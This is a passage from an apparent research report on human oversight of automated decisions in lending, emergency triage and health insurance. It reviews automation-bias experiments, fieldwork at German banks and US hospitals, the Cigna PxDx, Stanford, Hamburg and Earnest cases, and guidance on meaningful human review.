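| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 |

Bad advice hurt much more than good advice helped. Without heatmaps, on these figures, biased advice in a little over a fifth of cases would cancel the benefit of the standard model in the rest. Heatmaps recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost to biased advice, a difference small enough to be chance. They should have exposed the bias, because they could highlight parts of the image that had no bearing on the diagnosis.

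Heatmaps can work better in other settings. *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) reports a benefit for experts in visual inspection, in one experiment with workers at an electronics factory and another with a medical task. A factory worker can check the marked spot for a defect, but a clinician who sees a marked area on an X-ray still has the harder task of working out whether it is related to heart failure.

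The form of the advice seems to matter too. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), Adam and colleagues asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people to respond to calls to a fictitious crisis hotline about men in a mental health emergency. They could send medical help or the police. Without AI advice, their decisions did not depend on the man's race or religion. When a biased AI told them what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men.

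The bias disappeared from their decisions when the same system only flagged a risk of violence, without recommending an action. Adam and colleagues call the recommendation *prescriptive* and the flag *descriptive*. One can infer either from the other, since the AI recommended calling the police when it detected a risk of violence. But people who receive the flag still have to decide what to do, and apparently this was enough to make them use their own judgement again.

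Triage software that displays "level 2" gives prescriptive advice, while a display of the patient's estimated risk of needing intensive care would be closer to descriptive. Switching to the second display would not necessarily be better, because the risk scores in Green and Chen's loan experiment were descriptive and still made people more cautious. A descriptive display may also be slower to use, which matters in a triage queue.

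Large language models give advice in fluent prose, which could make their errors more persuasive. In a 2025 preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues describe a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They worked through six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the recommendations.

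Physicians who received recommendations with planted errors in three cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 84.9% for those whose recommendations had no planted errors. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors lowered accuracy only on those three cases, the loss on them was about twice as large. The model's age matters less than usual here because the researchers wrote the errors themselves.

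The Pakistani trial had no group that worked without AI, so part of the gap could be help that the second group didn't get, rather than harm from the wrong advice. Jabbour's study is stronger here because it included a baseline without advice, and clinicians did worse with biased advice than with none. The Pakistani trial mainly shows that training in critical evaluation did not prevent the loss. Every participant had received the training, so the trial doesn't show whether it reduced the loss.

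### Why people accept wrong advice

Psychologists studied automation bias in pilots and control-room operators long before banks and hospitals had much software to review. Parasuraman and Manzey, in their 2010 review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, treat attention as the main link between failing to monitor a machine and following its bad advice. People have limited attention and can reasonably direct it elsewhere when a machine is usually right. They may then miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm (an omission error) or act on a wrong recommendation (a commission error).

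An inattentive reviewer can open the right record and look at the figure that contradicts the recommendation without taking in what it means. A log of the records she opened would still make her review look careful.

Workload makes the problem worse. In the experiments Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed, people became complacent about a machine mainly when other tasks competed for their attention. A triage nurse watching a waiting room while entering vital signs is in that position, as is an underwriter with a queue and a daily target. But workload can't be the whole explanation, because biased advice lowered the accuracy of Jabbour's clinicians by 11 points even though they had only the survey in front of them.

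Another proposed cause is diffusion of responsibility. People in groups often make less effort because they expect others to do some of the work, and someone who works with a machine may treat it as a teammate. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether accountability would help, using students in a simulated flight task. Students made fewer automation errors when they expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, but not when they were accountable for other parts of the task.

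What people are accountable *for* may therefore matter more than how strictly they are held accountable. A lender that questions underwriters only about processing times shouldn't expect more careful reviews. Adding a second reviewer won't necessarily help either, because Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in both individuals and teams, and in both beginners and experts.

These mechanisms explain why people follow advice too readily, but not why the Joint Research Centre's bankers followed it too little. Whether people show automation bias or algorithm aversion may depend on what they think they are good at. Most professionals trust their own judgement when choosing between two people, whereas a clinician faced with an ambiguous X-ray has more reason to want help. No experiment described here tested this directly.

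### What online tasks leave out

A weakness of all these experiments is that the participants had little to lose. Bankers in the Joint Research Centre's study received €4.40 on average, and no real patient was affected when one of Jabbour's participants chose the wrong diagnosis. Real responsibility could change the results in either direction. A nurse who might lose her licence could check the software's advice more carefully, or she could follow it more closely because a mistake the system recommended is easier to defend than one she made against its advice.

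Most of these tasks also contained far more errors than a system in daily use should make. In the FCA experiment, 60% of the decisions were wrong, and in the language-model trial, half the advice given to one group was wrong. Frequent errors ought to make people suspicious, so participants may have caught a larger share of them than an underwriter would after months with software that is right 95% of the time. A short task also can't show how trust changes over months of use.

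The experiments probably also understate how well reviewers perform, because participants who read a written case can't learn anything the software doesn't know. In practice, an underwriter can telephone an applicant and a nurse can touch a patient's skin. The field experiments suggest that most of a reviewer's value comes from this extra information. The online studies mainly test whether people can spot a flaw in the advice using only the advice and a short file.

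Green and Chen accept that laypeople's behaviour isn't direct evidence about professionals, but argue that it is a better guide than it may seem. Judges show many of the same cognitive and racial biases as everyone else. Financial professionals are also subject to loss aversion and to priming (the influence of whatever has just been brought to mind), in some studies more so than laypeople. Earlier experiments with laypeople also found behaviour close to that of judges who used risk scores in court. The studies of professionals covered here support the argument up to a point, since clinicians and laypeople reacted to biased recommendations in the same way in Adam's experiment.

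Green and Chen propose using such experiments before an organisation adopts a system, followed by tests with its own staff. Records of real decisions are better evidence, but they take years of use to accumulate, and by then the system's mistakes have already affected many people. A lender could test its staff with planted cases and plausibly finish within a few weeks.

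## What interviews and observation in banks and hospitals found

When an underwriter lets a wrong recommendation through in a planted case, the result doesn't show whether she missed the error or noticed it and decided that objecting wasn't worth the trouble. The two problems need different remedies, and telling them apart usually requires asking her or watching her work. Interviews can also uncover disagreement that the software never records, such as a call to a colleague with more authority.

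People tend to describe their own work favourably in interviews. A few dozen interviews also can't show how common a practice is, though they are better evidence that it happens and of the reasons staff give for it.

### Two kinds of review in the same bank

HIIG's fieldwork on German traffic-light lending ran from May to September 2024, according to its project page, *Human in the Loop*. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) describes 13 interviews with 19 people. Ten worked for lenders, in jobs ranging from management and customer advice to auditing and IT. The other nine included debt counsellors, lawyers, and representatives of SCHUFA and BaFin, the German financial regulator. The researchers also held a roundtable with 13 experts but didn't observe staff making decisions.

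Front-desk staff can't decide green or red cases, and the same team's longer German report, *Human in the Loop im Feld Kreditvergabe* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), shows that they have little say over yellow ones either. They can send the risk analyst a recommendation, which the analyst is free to ignore. They can also look up the credit score and other data, but the system shows these only on request, and the interviewees said that front-desk staff rarely look.

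The risk analyst, however, receives the automated rating along with everything else the bank knows about the applicant, and seems largely free to disregard the rating. Interviewees said analysts usually make one or two decisions a day. The loan officers in Zhejiang, by comparison, had about half an hour with each applicant.

The same bank can therefore have nominal sign-off at the front desk and substantive sign-off by its analysts. It could truthfully tell a regulator that experienced people with wide discretion review its credit decisions, even though they review only the yellow cases.

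The front-desk employee still has some influence over red cases, because someone more senior reviews them only if she spots an exception or the customer expressly asks. One adviser described a man who had accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension was due to start. The money would easily have covered the gap, but the rating system recorded him as having no income. If the employee had only read out the red result, the application would have ended.

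Discretion can also work against the applicant. The same adviser said that colleagues in the credit department sometimes turn down a sound customer because another firm in the same industry once defaulted. A financial researcher recalled a bank's representative saying at a conference that an employee's bad gut feeling was enough to stop a consumer loan, even if everything looked fine on paper. Front-desk staff in such a bank can block a green case more easily than they can rescue a red one, and nobody would find out if the gut feeling behind a refusal was wrong.

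Züger and colleagues also suggest that an employee who fears serious consequences for a single wrong decision may study the case for longer and still be less willing to depart from the system's recommendation. An auditor who saw long review times and few overrides might then mistake fear for diligence. The researchers present this fear as one of several influences on reviewers and don't estimate how many employees feel it.

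Some employees also misunderstood what they were reviewing. Staff who used the recommendation system every day called it AI, while managers explained that it applied fixed rules. This misunderstanding could well affect how readily staff object to a recommendation. An adviser who thinks the system has learned from millions of past loans has a reason to doubt her own view of an unusual case. If she knew that managers had written the rules, she might ask whether they had considered severance pay when writing them.

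Most interviewees thought human expertise was superior, though some thought the system was more objective. One expert said that banking supervisors increasingly prefer automated processes to human discretion. If that is right, they are putting pressure on German lenders to reduce the discretion that data protection law encourages.

Züger and colleagues acknowledge that their interviews cover only a small part of a complex reality. According to the German report, three of the most vivid examples (the parents on leave, the severance payment and the industry with an earlier default) come from one HypoVereinsbank adviser who serves business customers. The study is good evidence that a manual route around the software exists at some banks, but it doesn't show how many applicants benefit from it.

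### Consultants who could not overrule the system

Other German bank employees have no such route. In *What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?*, Strich, Mayer and Fiedler (2021) studied a banking group with about 135,000 employees, which they gave the pseudonym Main Finance. In 2019 they interviewed 39 of its loan consultants, 14 of its managers and 11 people at the company that supplied its lending software. They also attended meetings and visited sites.

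The supplier's earlier software made recommendations that consultants could change or ignore. The version launched in 2017, which the researchers call CleverLoan, decides on private loans of up to $100,000 and sets their terms. The consultant enters the customer's details and tells them the result.

Strich and colleagues illustrate the change with an invented customer, Tim, who wants $80,000 to renovate his house. His consultant has known him for years. Previously, she would have noticed his occasional overdrafts and a loan from another bank, but approved him anyway. Now CleverLoan refuses him within minutes because he has too much debt, and it gives her a script for explaining why. He offers to pay more interest, but she can't accept. Her approval would have rested partly on their relationship, so the refusal may be better for the bank. Managers at Main Finance had blamed high default rates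 on consultants' subjective judgements, and the researchers report that defaults fell after CleverLoan arrived, though they give no figures.

A few people at CleverLoan's supplier know how the software makes decisions, but nobody at the bank does, not even its managers. The software learns from repayments, and after the refugee arrivals of 2015 it detected that people who had recently moved to Germany were more likely to default. It then began refusing anyone who had lived there for less than six months. The supplier's board had to approve this criterion, so the human sign-off came from the supplier rather than the lender, and it was given once for all applicants.

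Consultants who had made their own decisions before CleverLoan mostly felt demoted. They had seen themselves as problem solvers and "creative artists", and one compared the old job to being a mayor or a pastor. Now they described themselves as data entry assistants. Other consultants, who had come from the service desk or joined the bank recently, were much happier with the software. They could do the job only because it made the decisions. One said that "you can't actually make mistakes" when the decision isn't yours.

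The newer consultants also found refusals easier to deliver, because they could show an unhappy customer the result on the screen and avoid an argument. The consultants at Main Finance blamed the system, at least in front of customers, whereas Elish warned that people may take the blame when automated systems fail. Another newer consultant said that she followed the system's script so that customers would at least feel well advised. Customers may leave thinking that a professional assessed their case, when the consultant had no part in the decision and may not be able to explain it.

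The experienced consultants looked for other ways to matter. Some used CleverLoan's notifications to call customers who had applied for credit elsewhere and offer to combine their debts. Others concentrated on selling savings plans or pensions. Many stressed that they could handle complicated questions that their newer colleagues could not. Some changed the details they entered about a customer, hoping for a different decision. One explained that a consultant might do this simply because the customer seemed nice, and that it gave the consultant back some of the old power.

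An override log would miss these changes. Suppose CleverLoan refuses 300 of 1,000 applications, and consultants then alter the details in ten of the refused cases and get approvals. Because staff followed the system's final decision every time, the bank's records will show an override rate of zero, although people changed ten results. Nobody will have recorded or checked their reasons. When the ten borrowers repay or default, the software will also learn from false information about them.

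The supplier noticed the manipulation. It can see when a consultant gets a refusal, changes an entry and tries again, though correcting a typing mistake leaves the same record. Its former chief executive told the researchers that the company tolerated some manipulation. A single consultant usually faced no consequences, but a cluster of cases in one branch prompted a response. The bank bore any loss from a manipulated application.

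Main Finance took away its consultants' authority but left them some discretion, which some used in secret, where they were least likely to use it well. A legitimate way to challenge a refusal, like the manual process at some traffic-light banks, would give consultants less reason to alter entries and would leave a record of their arguments. But neither study tested whether this would reduce manipulation, and consultants who mainly want to help people they like might both challenge refusals and alter entries.

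Newer consultants had often kept quiet when they didn't understand a result, because they worried that asking would make them look incompetent to colleagues. They asked more once they could contact the supplier by live chat without colleagues knowing. This is encouraging for anyone designing a review process, although a consultant who gets an explanation still can't change the decision. Strich and colleagues worry that errors could go undetected when the people using the software don't know enough about lending to question it.

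These findings come from one German group at one point in time. German employment law often prevents an employer from dismissing staff or cutting their pay when technology takes over their tasks, so consultants with less protection might have been more afraid to interfere. Consultants who altered entries also had good reason to play it down in an interview, so the study can't show how many did.

### Nurses who had to pass on the alerts

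Doctors at Duke University's health system in North Carolina didn't always take advice from Sepsis Watch seriously enough to act on it. The software uses deep learning to estimate a patient's risk of developing sepsis.

Duke introduced the tool in November 2018. *Repairing Innovation*, by Elish and Watkins, traces how it became part of the emergency department's work. PS News (2023) describes the research as a two-year study. Rapid-response nurses relayed the tool's warnings to the doctors.

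Nurses who passed the AI system's warnings on to doctors were in an awkward position. In *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, Dina Sarro, a nurse practitioner at Duke, recalled that doctors sometimes responded with indifference or suspicion. When they asked why the system had flagged a patient, she had no good answer "because it's based on an algorithm". She was asking them to act on a judgement that was not her own. The tool also upset the usual relations between doctors and nurses, because nurses were now warning doctors about the doctors' own patients.

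A doctor who asks why an alert fired is doing what a good reviewer should do. However, the person delivering the alert had no reasons to pass on. The doctor could still examine the patient, which is probably the better check, but he first had to decide that the warning was worth a visit.

Elish and Watkins call what the nurses did "repair work" because they were mending working relationships that the software had disrupted. According to Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*, a discussion between Elish, Sarro and a Duke programme manager, the nurses drew on their knowledge of the team's schedules and developed new ways of working that made the alerts easier for doctors to accept. A nurse who knows when a doctor is likely to be free can time a call better than software that sends a warning as soon as a score crosses a threshold.

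A log that records only the alert and the doctor's response would include none of this, so a hospital might credit the software with results that partly depended on the nurses. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which helped build Sepsis Watch, reports that Duke has doubled its performance on a standard set of sepsis treatment steps due within three hours. Even if the project caused all of that improvement, another hospital that bought the same software without giving nurses time for this work might improve much less.

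Easier acceptance does not guarantee better decisions. Suppose doctors examine 40 of every 100 patients the system flags, and a nurse's tact raises this to 70. If 20 of the 100 have sepsis, doctors could find at most two more of them in the extra 30 visits if they were already seeing 18, but up to 12 more if they were seeing only eight. The fieldwork explains how nurses got doctors to listen, but a hospital would need data on patient outcomes to know how much good that did.

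The findings come from one health system and one tool. Elish worked closely with the people who built the tool, and she is a co-author of *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019), on using deep learning to support clinical decisions. Working with the builders probably gave her better access than an outsider would have had, but it also makes her a less independent judge of whether the project was worthwhile. Her account of the nurses' work is more credible because it doesn't make the software look good.

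### A promise about overrides

When UMass Memorial introduced KATE, a tool that alerts a nurse if the triage level she chose differs from its own, experienced nurses raised concerns about the tool's mistakes and their own liability. In TechTarget's *Using AI to support nurses managing ED triage*, Ken Shanahan, a senior director at the hospital, says its leaders worked with the Massachusetts Nurses Association and the local union's bargaining committee to make clear that nurses would have the final say and would not get into trouble for overriding the tool.

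This goes further than a promise not to use KATE's data to punish mistakes, because it protects nurses who disagree with KATE. The union's involvement should also help, since the union could hold the hospital to its promise if a nurse were disciplined after an override. But the hospital can't decide how a court or a licensing board will treat a nurse who rejects a correct warning and whose patient dies, so nurses who worry about liability may still find it safer to agree.

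Shanahan's job is to make the triage system work, so he has an interest in presenting the arrangement as a success. TechTarget quotes no nurse or union representative who could say whether staff believed the assurance. A better test would be how managers responded when a nurse overrode KATE and turned out to be wrong.

Shanahan describes one such case, from the first few weeks. A nurse disagreed with KATE about how ill a patient was, and about 20 minutes later the patient had a seizure. By his account, the nurse concluded that KATE had picked up something she hadn't, and the episode won staff over. He doesn't mention any punishment, which fits the promise. But a story like this can discourage overrides without any threat from management. Nurses are more likely to hear about overrides that went wrong, because there is usually no story to tell when a colleague rejects an alert and her patient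 is fine.

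## Cases in which regulators, courts or journalists examined the sign-off

Interviewers depend on what employees choose to tell them. Courts can order companies to hand over documents, regulators can fine them, and journalists sometimes obtain internal records. Their cases therefore contain details that interviews would not produce, though many of those details are still allegations.

Two of the four cases here concern lenders, and a third concerns a hospital that ranked its own staff for vaccination. The fourth concerns Cigna, an insurer that decides whether to pay for care a patient has already had. Cigna does not judge how urgently patients need care, but its case is included because internal records show how long its doctors took to sign.

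| | Cigna | Stanford | Hamburg card issuer | Earnest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who signed? | Doctors employed by the insurer | Hospital leaders, for the whole list | Nobody | Underwriters, on some applications |
| What did they see? | Flagged claims without patient files, according to former staff | Not public | Nothing | Not public |
| How long did they have? | 1.2 seconds per refusal on average, according to internal documents | Weeks for the formula; unknown for the final list | No time | Not public |
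| Could they change the result? | Formally yes; nobody has published how often they did | Yes | No | Yes, on the applications they handled |
| What is established? | Cigna used the system; whether its doctors reviewed anything is still in dispute | The list left out nearly all residents, and leaders apologised | The authority imposed a fine | Earnest settled without admitting wrongdoing |

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

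In March 2023 ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, and The Capitol Forum described a Cigna process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Cigna keeps a list of tests and treatments, with the diagnoses for which it considers each one medically necessary. Software compares the codes on a bill with the list. Cigna pays automatically if they match and otherwise sends the claim to a medical director, a doctor it employs to review claims. Many states require such a review before an insurer refuses a claim on medical grounds.

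Former employees told the reporters that medical directors saw no patient records and signed the refusals in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one doctor said. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average speed.

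With that average, the doctors could have reviewed very few claims carefully. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours. That is enough time for 1,200 five-minute reviews, or 0.4% of the total, if the doctors spent no time on the rest.

Former executives told ProPublica that Cigna's usual process, in which a nurse screened a claim before a medical director reviewed it, could cost a few hundred dollars per refusal, so the company had simply paid many cheap claims. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list, and estimated that this would lead to more than 17,800 extra refusals a year and save about $2.4 million. That is roughly $135 per refusal, so the usual review would probably have cost more than it saved. Refusing these claims was worthwhile only if the doctor spent almost no time on each one.

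Managers made the human decision that mattered when they put the test on the list. They made it once for every future patient, much as a bank's managers choose a cut-off score.

Cigna gives a different account on its website. It says it uses PxDx for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through it. Refusals make up less than 1% of all its claims. Doctors can resubmit a refused claim with a corrected code, and patients who used a provider in Cigna's network should not get a bill. Cigna also says that medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match and have no incentive to refuse them.

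Much of this is compatible with ProPublica's report. If the 300,000 refusals were the remaining 6%, about 5 million claims went through PxDx in those two months and Cigna paid 4.7 million of them. PxDx then looks less like a system for refusing claims, but these figures don't show what the doctors did with the 300,000 that were refused.

The two accounts conflict on that point. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built PxDx, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed its refusals. Cigna (2024) called the article misleading in its motion to dismiss a lawsuit over PxDx, yet relied on Muney's remarks in the same article that the process was meant to prevent unneeded care and cheaply identify claims Cigna had a right to refuse. Muney may be right about both the purpose and the lack of review.

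Cigna (2023) also objected to the word "algorithm" because the software only matches codes. This distinction matters little for sign-off, since a fixed list can determine the outcome of a case as completely as a complex model can.

Nick van Terheyden's case shows what a review might have found. Van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had bone pain, and a blood test confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read the file and found the test medically necessary, and Cigna paid.

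This case also suggests that opening the file is not enough, since the second doctor apparently had the records and still decided poorly. It doesn't show how many PxDx refusals were wrong, and many may have been right, particularly for treatments such as chemical peels. But few patients would have found out whether theirs was right, because Cigna expected only 5% to appeal. At that rate, about 285,000 of the 300,000 refusals would not have reached an appeal reviewer, although some doctors may have resubmitted their claims with a new code.

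### What the courts have decided about Cigna

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Some of their health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna replied that its doctors made that decision because they were the ones using PxDx.

In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected Cigna's reading of the plans. He found that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plans' plain language. Cigna's reading failed even under the most lenient standard, which gives a plan's administrator wide freedom to interpret the plan. California law also allows only a licensed and competent health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Drozd thought that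 doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm.

Drozd's ruling is probably the clearest statement by an American court that a doctor who merely signs a decision hasn't made it. But he was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so he had to assume that the patients' allegations were true. He did not find that Cigna's doctors had spent 1.2 seconds per claim.

The patients also lost several important points. The judge accepted that PxDx had played no part in three of the six plaintiffs' claims, because a Cigna medical officer stated that the company sends a specific letter after every PxDx refusal and that those three had received none. The plaintiffs offered no evidence to the contrary. The three had wrongly blamed PxDx, which is an easy mistake when a refusal letter doesn't explain how the insurer reached its decision.

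Drozd also dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for the unpaid benefits because they hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment, but he allowed them to try again. The patients could still argue that nobody had reviewed their claims, even though they hadn't yet shown that a proper review would have approved them.

In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary, but denied that PxDx was an algorithm. It also made a general denial of the allegations in the paragraph that contained the 1.2-second figure, and gave no alternative figure.

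The two sides were still gathering evidence on 24 August, when they filed their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the lawyers were coordinating interviews of its witnesses with a similar case in Connecticut. They proposed that the plaintiffs ask the court by 29 October 2026 to let the case proceed on behalf of a larger group of patients. The final written arguments on that request would be due in March 2027, so a finding about what the doctors did is unlikely before then.

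HealthLeaders, a trade publication for hospital executives, reported that ProPublica's article also led to a House committee investigation of Cigna and a Senate inquiry into algorithmic refusals of coverage in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of public health insurance for older Americans.

### Stanford's vaccine list

Stanford's reviewers had far more time than Cigna's, but the result was still bad. In December 2020, Stanford Medicine used a formula to rank its staff for the 5,000 doses in its first round of Covid-19 vaccinations. Only seven of its more than 1,300 residents and fellows (doctors in training) made the first group. Many of them treated Covid patients in person, while some of the people ranked ahead of them had been working from home.

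That month, Eileen Guo and Karen Hao, reporting for MIT Technology Review, obtained a description of the formula, which used no machine learning. It gave staff points for their age, with extra points for those over 65 or under 25, and for how common Covid was in their job and department. Most residents were between 25 and 65, so they didn't get the extra points for age. They also rotate between departments, so they got no points for working in a particular one. The formula counted infections among staff whether or not they had caught the virus from patients.

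A manager told protesting residents that ethicists and infectious disease experts had worked on the algorithm for weeks. The residents said leaders knew about the problem two days before announcing the plan and went ahead anyway. Stanford's leaders apologised and promised to revise the list.

These leaders had the authority to change the result, experts to consult and at least some time, but they seem to have lacked a useful view of the output. Checking the list one name at a time might not have helped, because a low score for a 30-year-old with no fixed department looks reasonable on its own. Counting the people selected in each job would have revealed the error within minutes. If the residents are right about the two days, someone did notice the error, and the failure was the decision not to act on it.

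The journalists established how the formula worked and whom it left out. The public evidence doesn't show who approved the final list or what that person saw. The case also concerns staff rather than patients, and ranking employees once, in a hurry, may work quite differently from triaging patients every day. It is still relevant to triage software because it shows that a panel of experts can approve rules without noticing how they affect a particular group.

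### The Hamburg fine

Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) fined an unnamed financial company €492,000, as it announced in *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), an interim report on the year's fines. The company had automatically refused credit card applications from several customers despite their good credit standing. The GDPR Enforcement Tracker, a database of European fines, describes a system that decided applications with no human input.

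The Tracker also calls these refusals incorrect. That is plausible, but the applicants' good credit standing doesn't prove it, since a card issuer might also refuse someone whose identity or income it can't verify. The company could have settled the question by explaining each refusal, but it didn't. According to datenschutz notizen, a German data protection blog, the authority fined the company for failing to give customers meaningful information about the refusals.

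The law firm Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information’s €492,000* (2025) treats the fine as a sign of growing regulatory scrutiny of algorithmic decisions. The fine is weaker evidence that regulators are scrutinising human review, because no employee was involved and the authority therefore did not have to decide whether an employee's involvement was real.

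In an earlier Berlin case, the offence was also a missing explanation. In *Computer sagt Nein* ("Computer says no", BlnBDI, 2023), Berlin's data protection authority announced a €300,000 fine against a bank that had not been open about why it automatically refused a credit card application.

### The Earnest settlement

The Massachusetts case, by contrast, concerns people who had too much freedom to decide. In July 2025 the state's attorney general, Andrea Campbell, announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a company that makes and refinances student loans. Her office alleged that Earnest's automated underwriting put Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants at risk of unfair treatment.

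The model's inputs included the average default rate of former students from the applicant's college. This could penalise reliable borrowers because others from their college had struggled to repay, and Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely to have attended such colleges. Earnest also automatically refused applicants who were neither citizens nor permanent residents. Campbell's office alleged that the company had not tested its models for such effects and had given some applicants inaccurate reasons for refusal.

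The attorney general alleged that Earnest had trained its models on arbitrary, discretionary human decisions. A model trained on underwriters' decisions instead of repayment records learns the underwriters' preferences, including any unfair ones, rather than which borrowers repaid.

Training a model on underwriters' past decisions can make their later sign-off look better than it is. If underwriters approve 80% of applicants from one group of colleges and 60% of equally sound applicants from another, a model trained on those decisions will reproduce the gap. When the underwriters then review its recommendations, they will mostly agree, because the model is repeating their own habits. An auditor might mistake this agreement for independent confirmation.

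The settlement required Earnest to set up written policies and test its models for unfair effects. Those terms are useful evidence of what a regulator now expects from a lender. They don't establish what Earnest's underwriters did, since the company admitted nothing and no court examined the allegations. The public account also doesn't include how long an underwriter spent on a file or how often one changed the model's result.

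### New laws and the lack of 2026 findings

California's SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, is the best-known law on this problem in health insurance. It amended the same section of the state's health code that the Cigna plaintiffs rely on. It lets insurers use software to help review claims, but the software may not refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issues may do that, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances.

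SB 1120 covers artificial intelligence, algorithms and "other software tools", so an insurer can't avoid it by arguing that its program only matches codes. The law requires doctors to consider the patient's history, which they can't easily do if they never see it. But it sets no minimum review time, so an insurer could put the history on the screen and still give its doctors targets that leave no time to read it. It also doesn't require insurers to publish how often their doctors disagree with the software.

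An Arizona law that took effect in mid-2026 went a little further. It requires a medical director to review each refusal individually and use independent medical judgement, without relying solely on a recommendation from any other source. The word "individually" seems to rule out signing refusals 50 at a time. Both laws apply to insurers, so neither covers a triage nurse or a loan underwriter.

No fine, settlement or final judgment from 2026 appears to have depended on whether a reviewer in lending or clinical prioritisation had really examined the cases. The German SCHUFA rulings come closest, but they depend on how heavily lenders relied on a score. The Cigna lawsuits could produce such a finding if they reach trial, though it would concern an insurer's payments.

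### Why the cases can't show how often sign-off fails

Investigators look at a sign-off after something has gone wrong, so their cases are a very unrepresentative sample and can't show how common nominal sign-off is. If investigators exposed ten lenders for nominal sign-off, those could be ten of 100 such lenders or ten of 500.

The people who complained were also unusually well placed to notice a problem. Van Terheyden is a doctor and could tell that his test was justified. Stanford's residents could compare themselves with colleagues who had been offered a vaccine. The Hamburg customers had good credit, so a refusal surprised them. An applicant with a mediocre credit record would probably assume that she deserved to be refused, even if a reviewer would have approved her. Hardly anyone complains about a mistake in their favour, such as a loan that an inattentive underwriter should have refused.

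Companies that keep good records are more likely to be exposed. ProPublica could report that Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case because Cigna tracked their speed. A company with equally hasty reviewers and no such figures would have been much harder to investigate, so the best-documented case may not be the worst.

To estimate how common nominal sign-off is, a regulator would have to choose organisations at random and inspect a random sample of signed decisions at each, including those nobody had complained about. If it inspected 100 lenders and found nominal sign-off at 20, the true share would plausibly lie between about 13% and 29%, which is a rough range but more informative about frequency than any number of scandals.

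## Safeguards that make a review more than a signature

An inspector who drew such a random sample would still have to decide what counts as evidence of a real review. *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), from the ICO, the British regulator, quotes a survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they check its output and 67% reported significant checking. Asking the organisation isn't enough, since Cigna would presumably also have said that its medical directors checked the output.

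Data protection authorities have published practical advice on what to look for. The Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published a consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), and announced its final guidance that July in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025). The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, published *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) and then *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). Most of this is advice rather than test results, and the evidence for individual safeguards varies a lot.

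### Authority to change the result

The EDPS wants employers to write the power to override into the reviewer's task description. It also wants reviewers to be able to halt the whole system if they suspect a systematic fault, because an override corrects only one case. If the software starts reading annual incomes as monthly ones, an underwriter who notices can correct her own files, but her colleagues may still approve loans based on the same error. Halting the system is disruptive, though, because all automatic decisions stop until somebody finds the fault.

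The trade credit experiment is the best evidence for giving people more authority. Late payment fell after suppliers got an easier way to change the recommended limit. But the car lender's underwriters also had authority, and they used some of it to win business from risky borrowers.

Reviewers may have formal authority to override a system but little practical ability to do so. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could override it, but the EDPS reports that they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives a simpler example, a manager who sees at once that a performance alert concerns the wrong employee but has never learned how to correct the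 system. The simplest way to test whether reviewers can override a system is to ask one to change a result while an auditor watches.

### Information beyond the score

A reviewer who has only the data the software used can do little more than give a second opinion, and at Mount Sinai the nurses' second opinions added nothing to the model's accuracy. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests letting reviewers correct the data, add to it and contact the person concerned. Software might treat an enormous sum as a sign of fraud when someone has misplaced a comma, an error a reviewer would probably recognise. It might also misinterpret an address field left empty because the applicant's address is secret for her protection, whereas a reviewer could ask about it.

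In the microloan experiment, extra information reduced defaults only when evaluators also saw an explanation of the software's output. But the EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple but limited explanation.

Gathering more facts takes time, creates more room for personal bias, and can feel intrusive to the applicant. A lender could avoid this by putting a link to a 60-page file beside a large red risk score and saying that its reviewers have full information. But the Dutch regulator warns that too much data can overwhelm a reviewer and that a red score can imply guilt.

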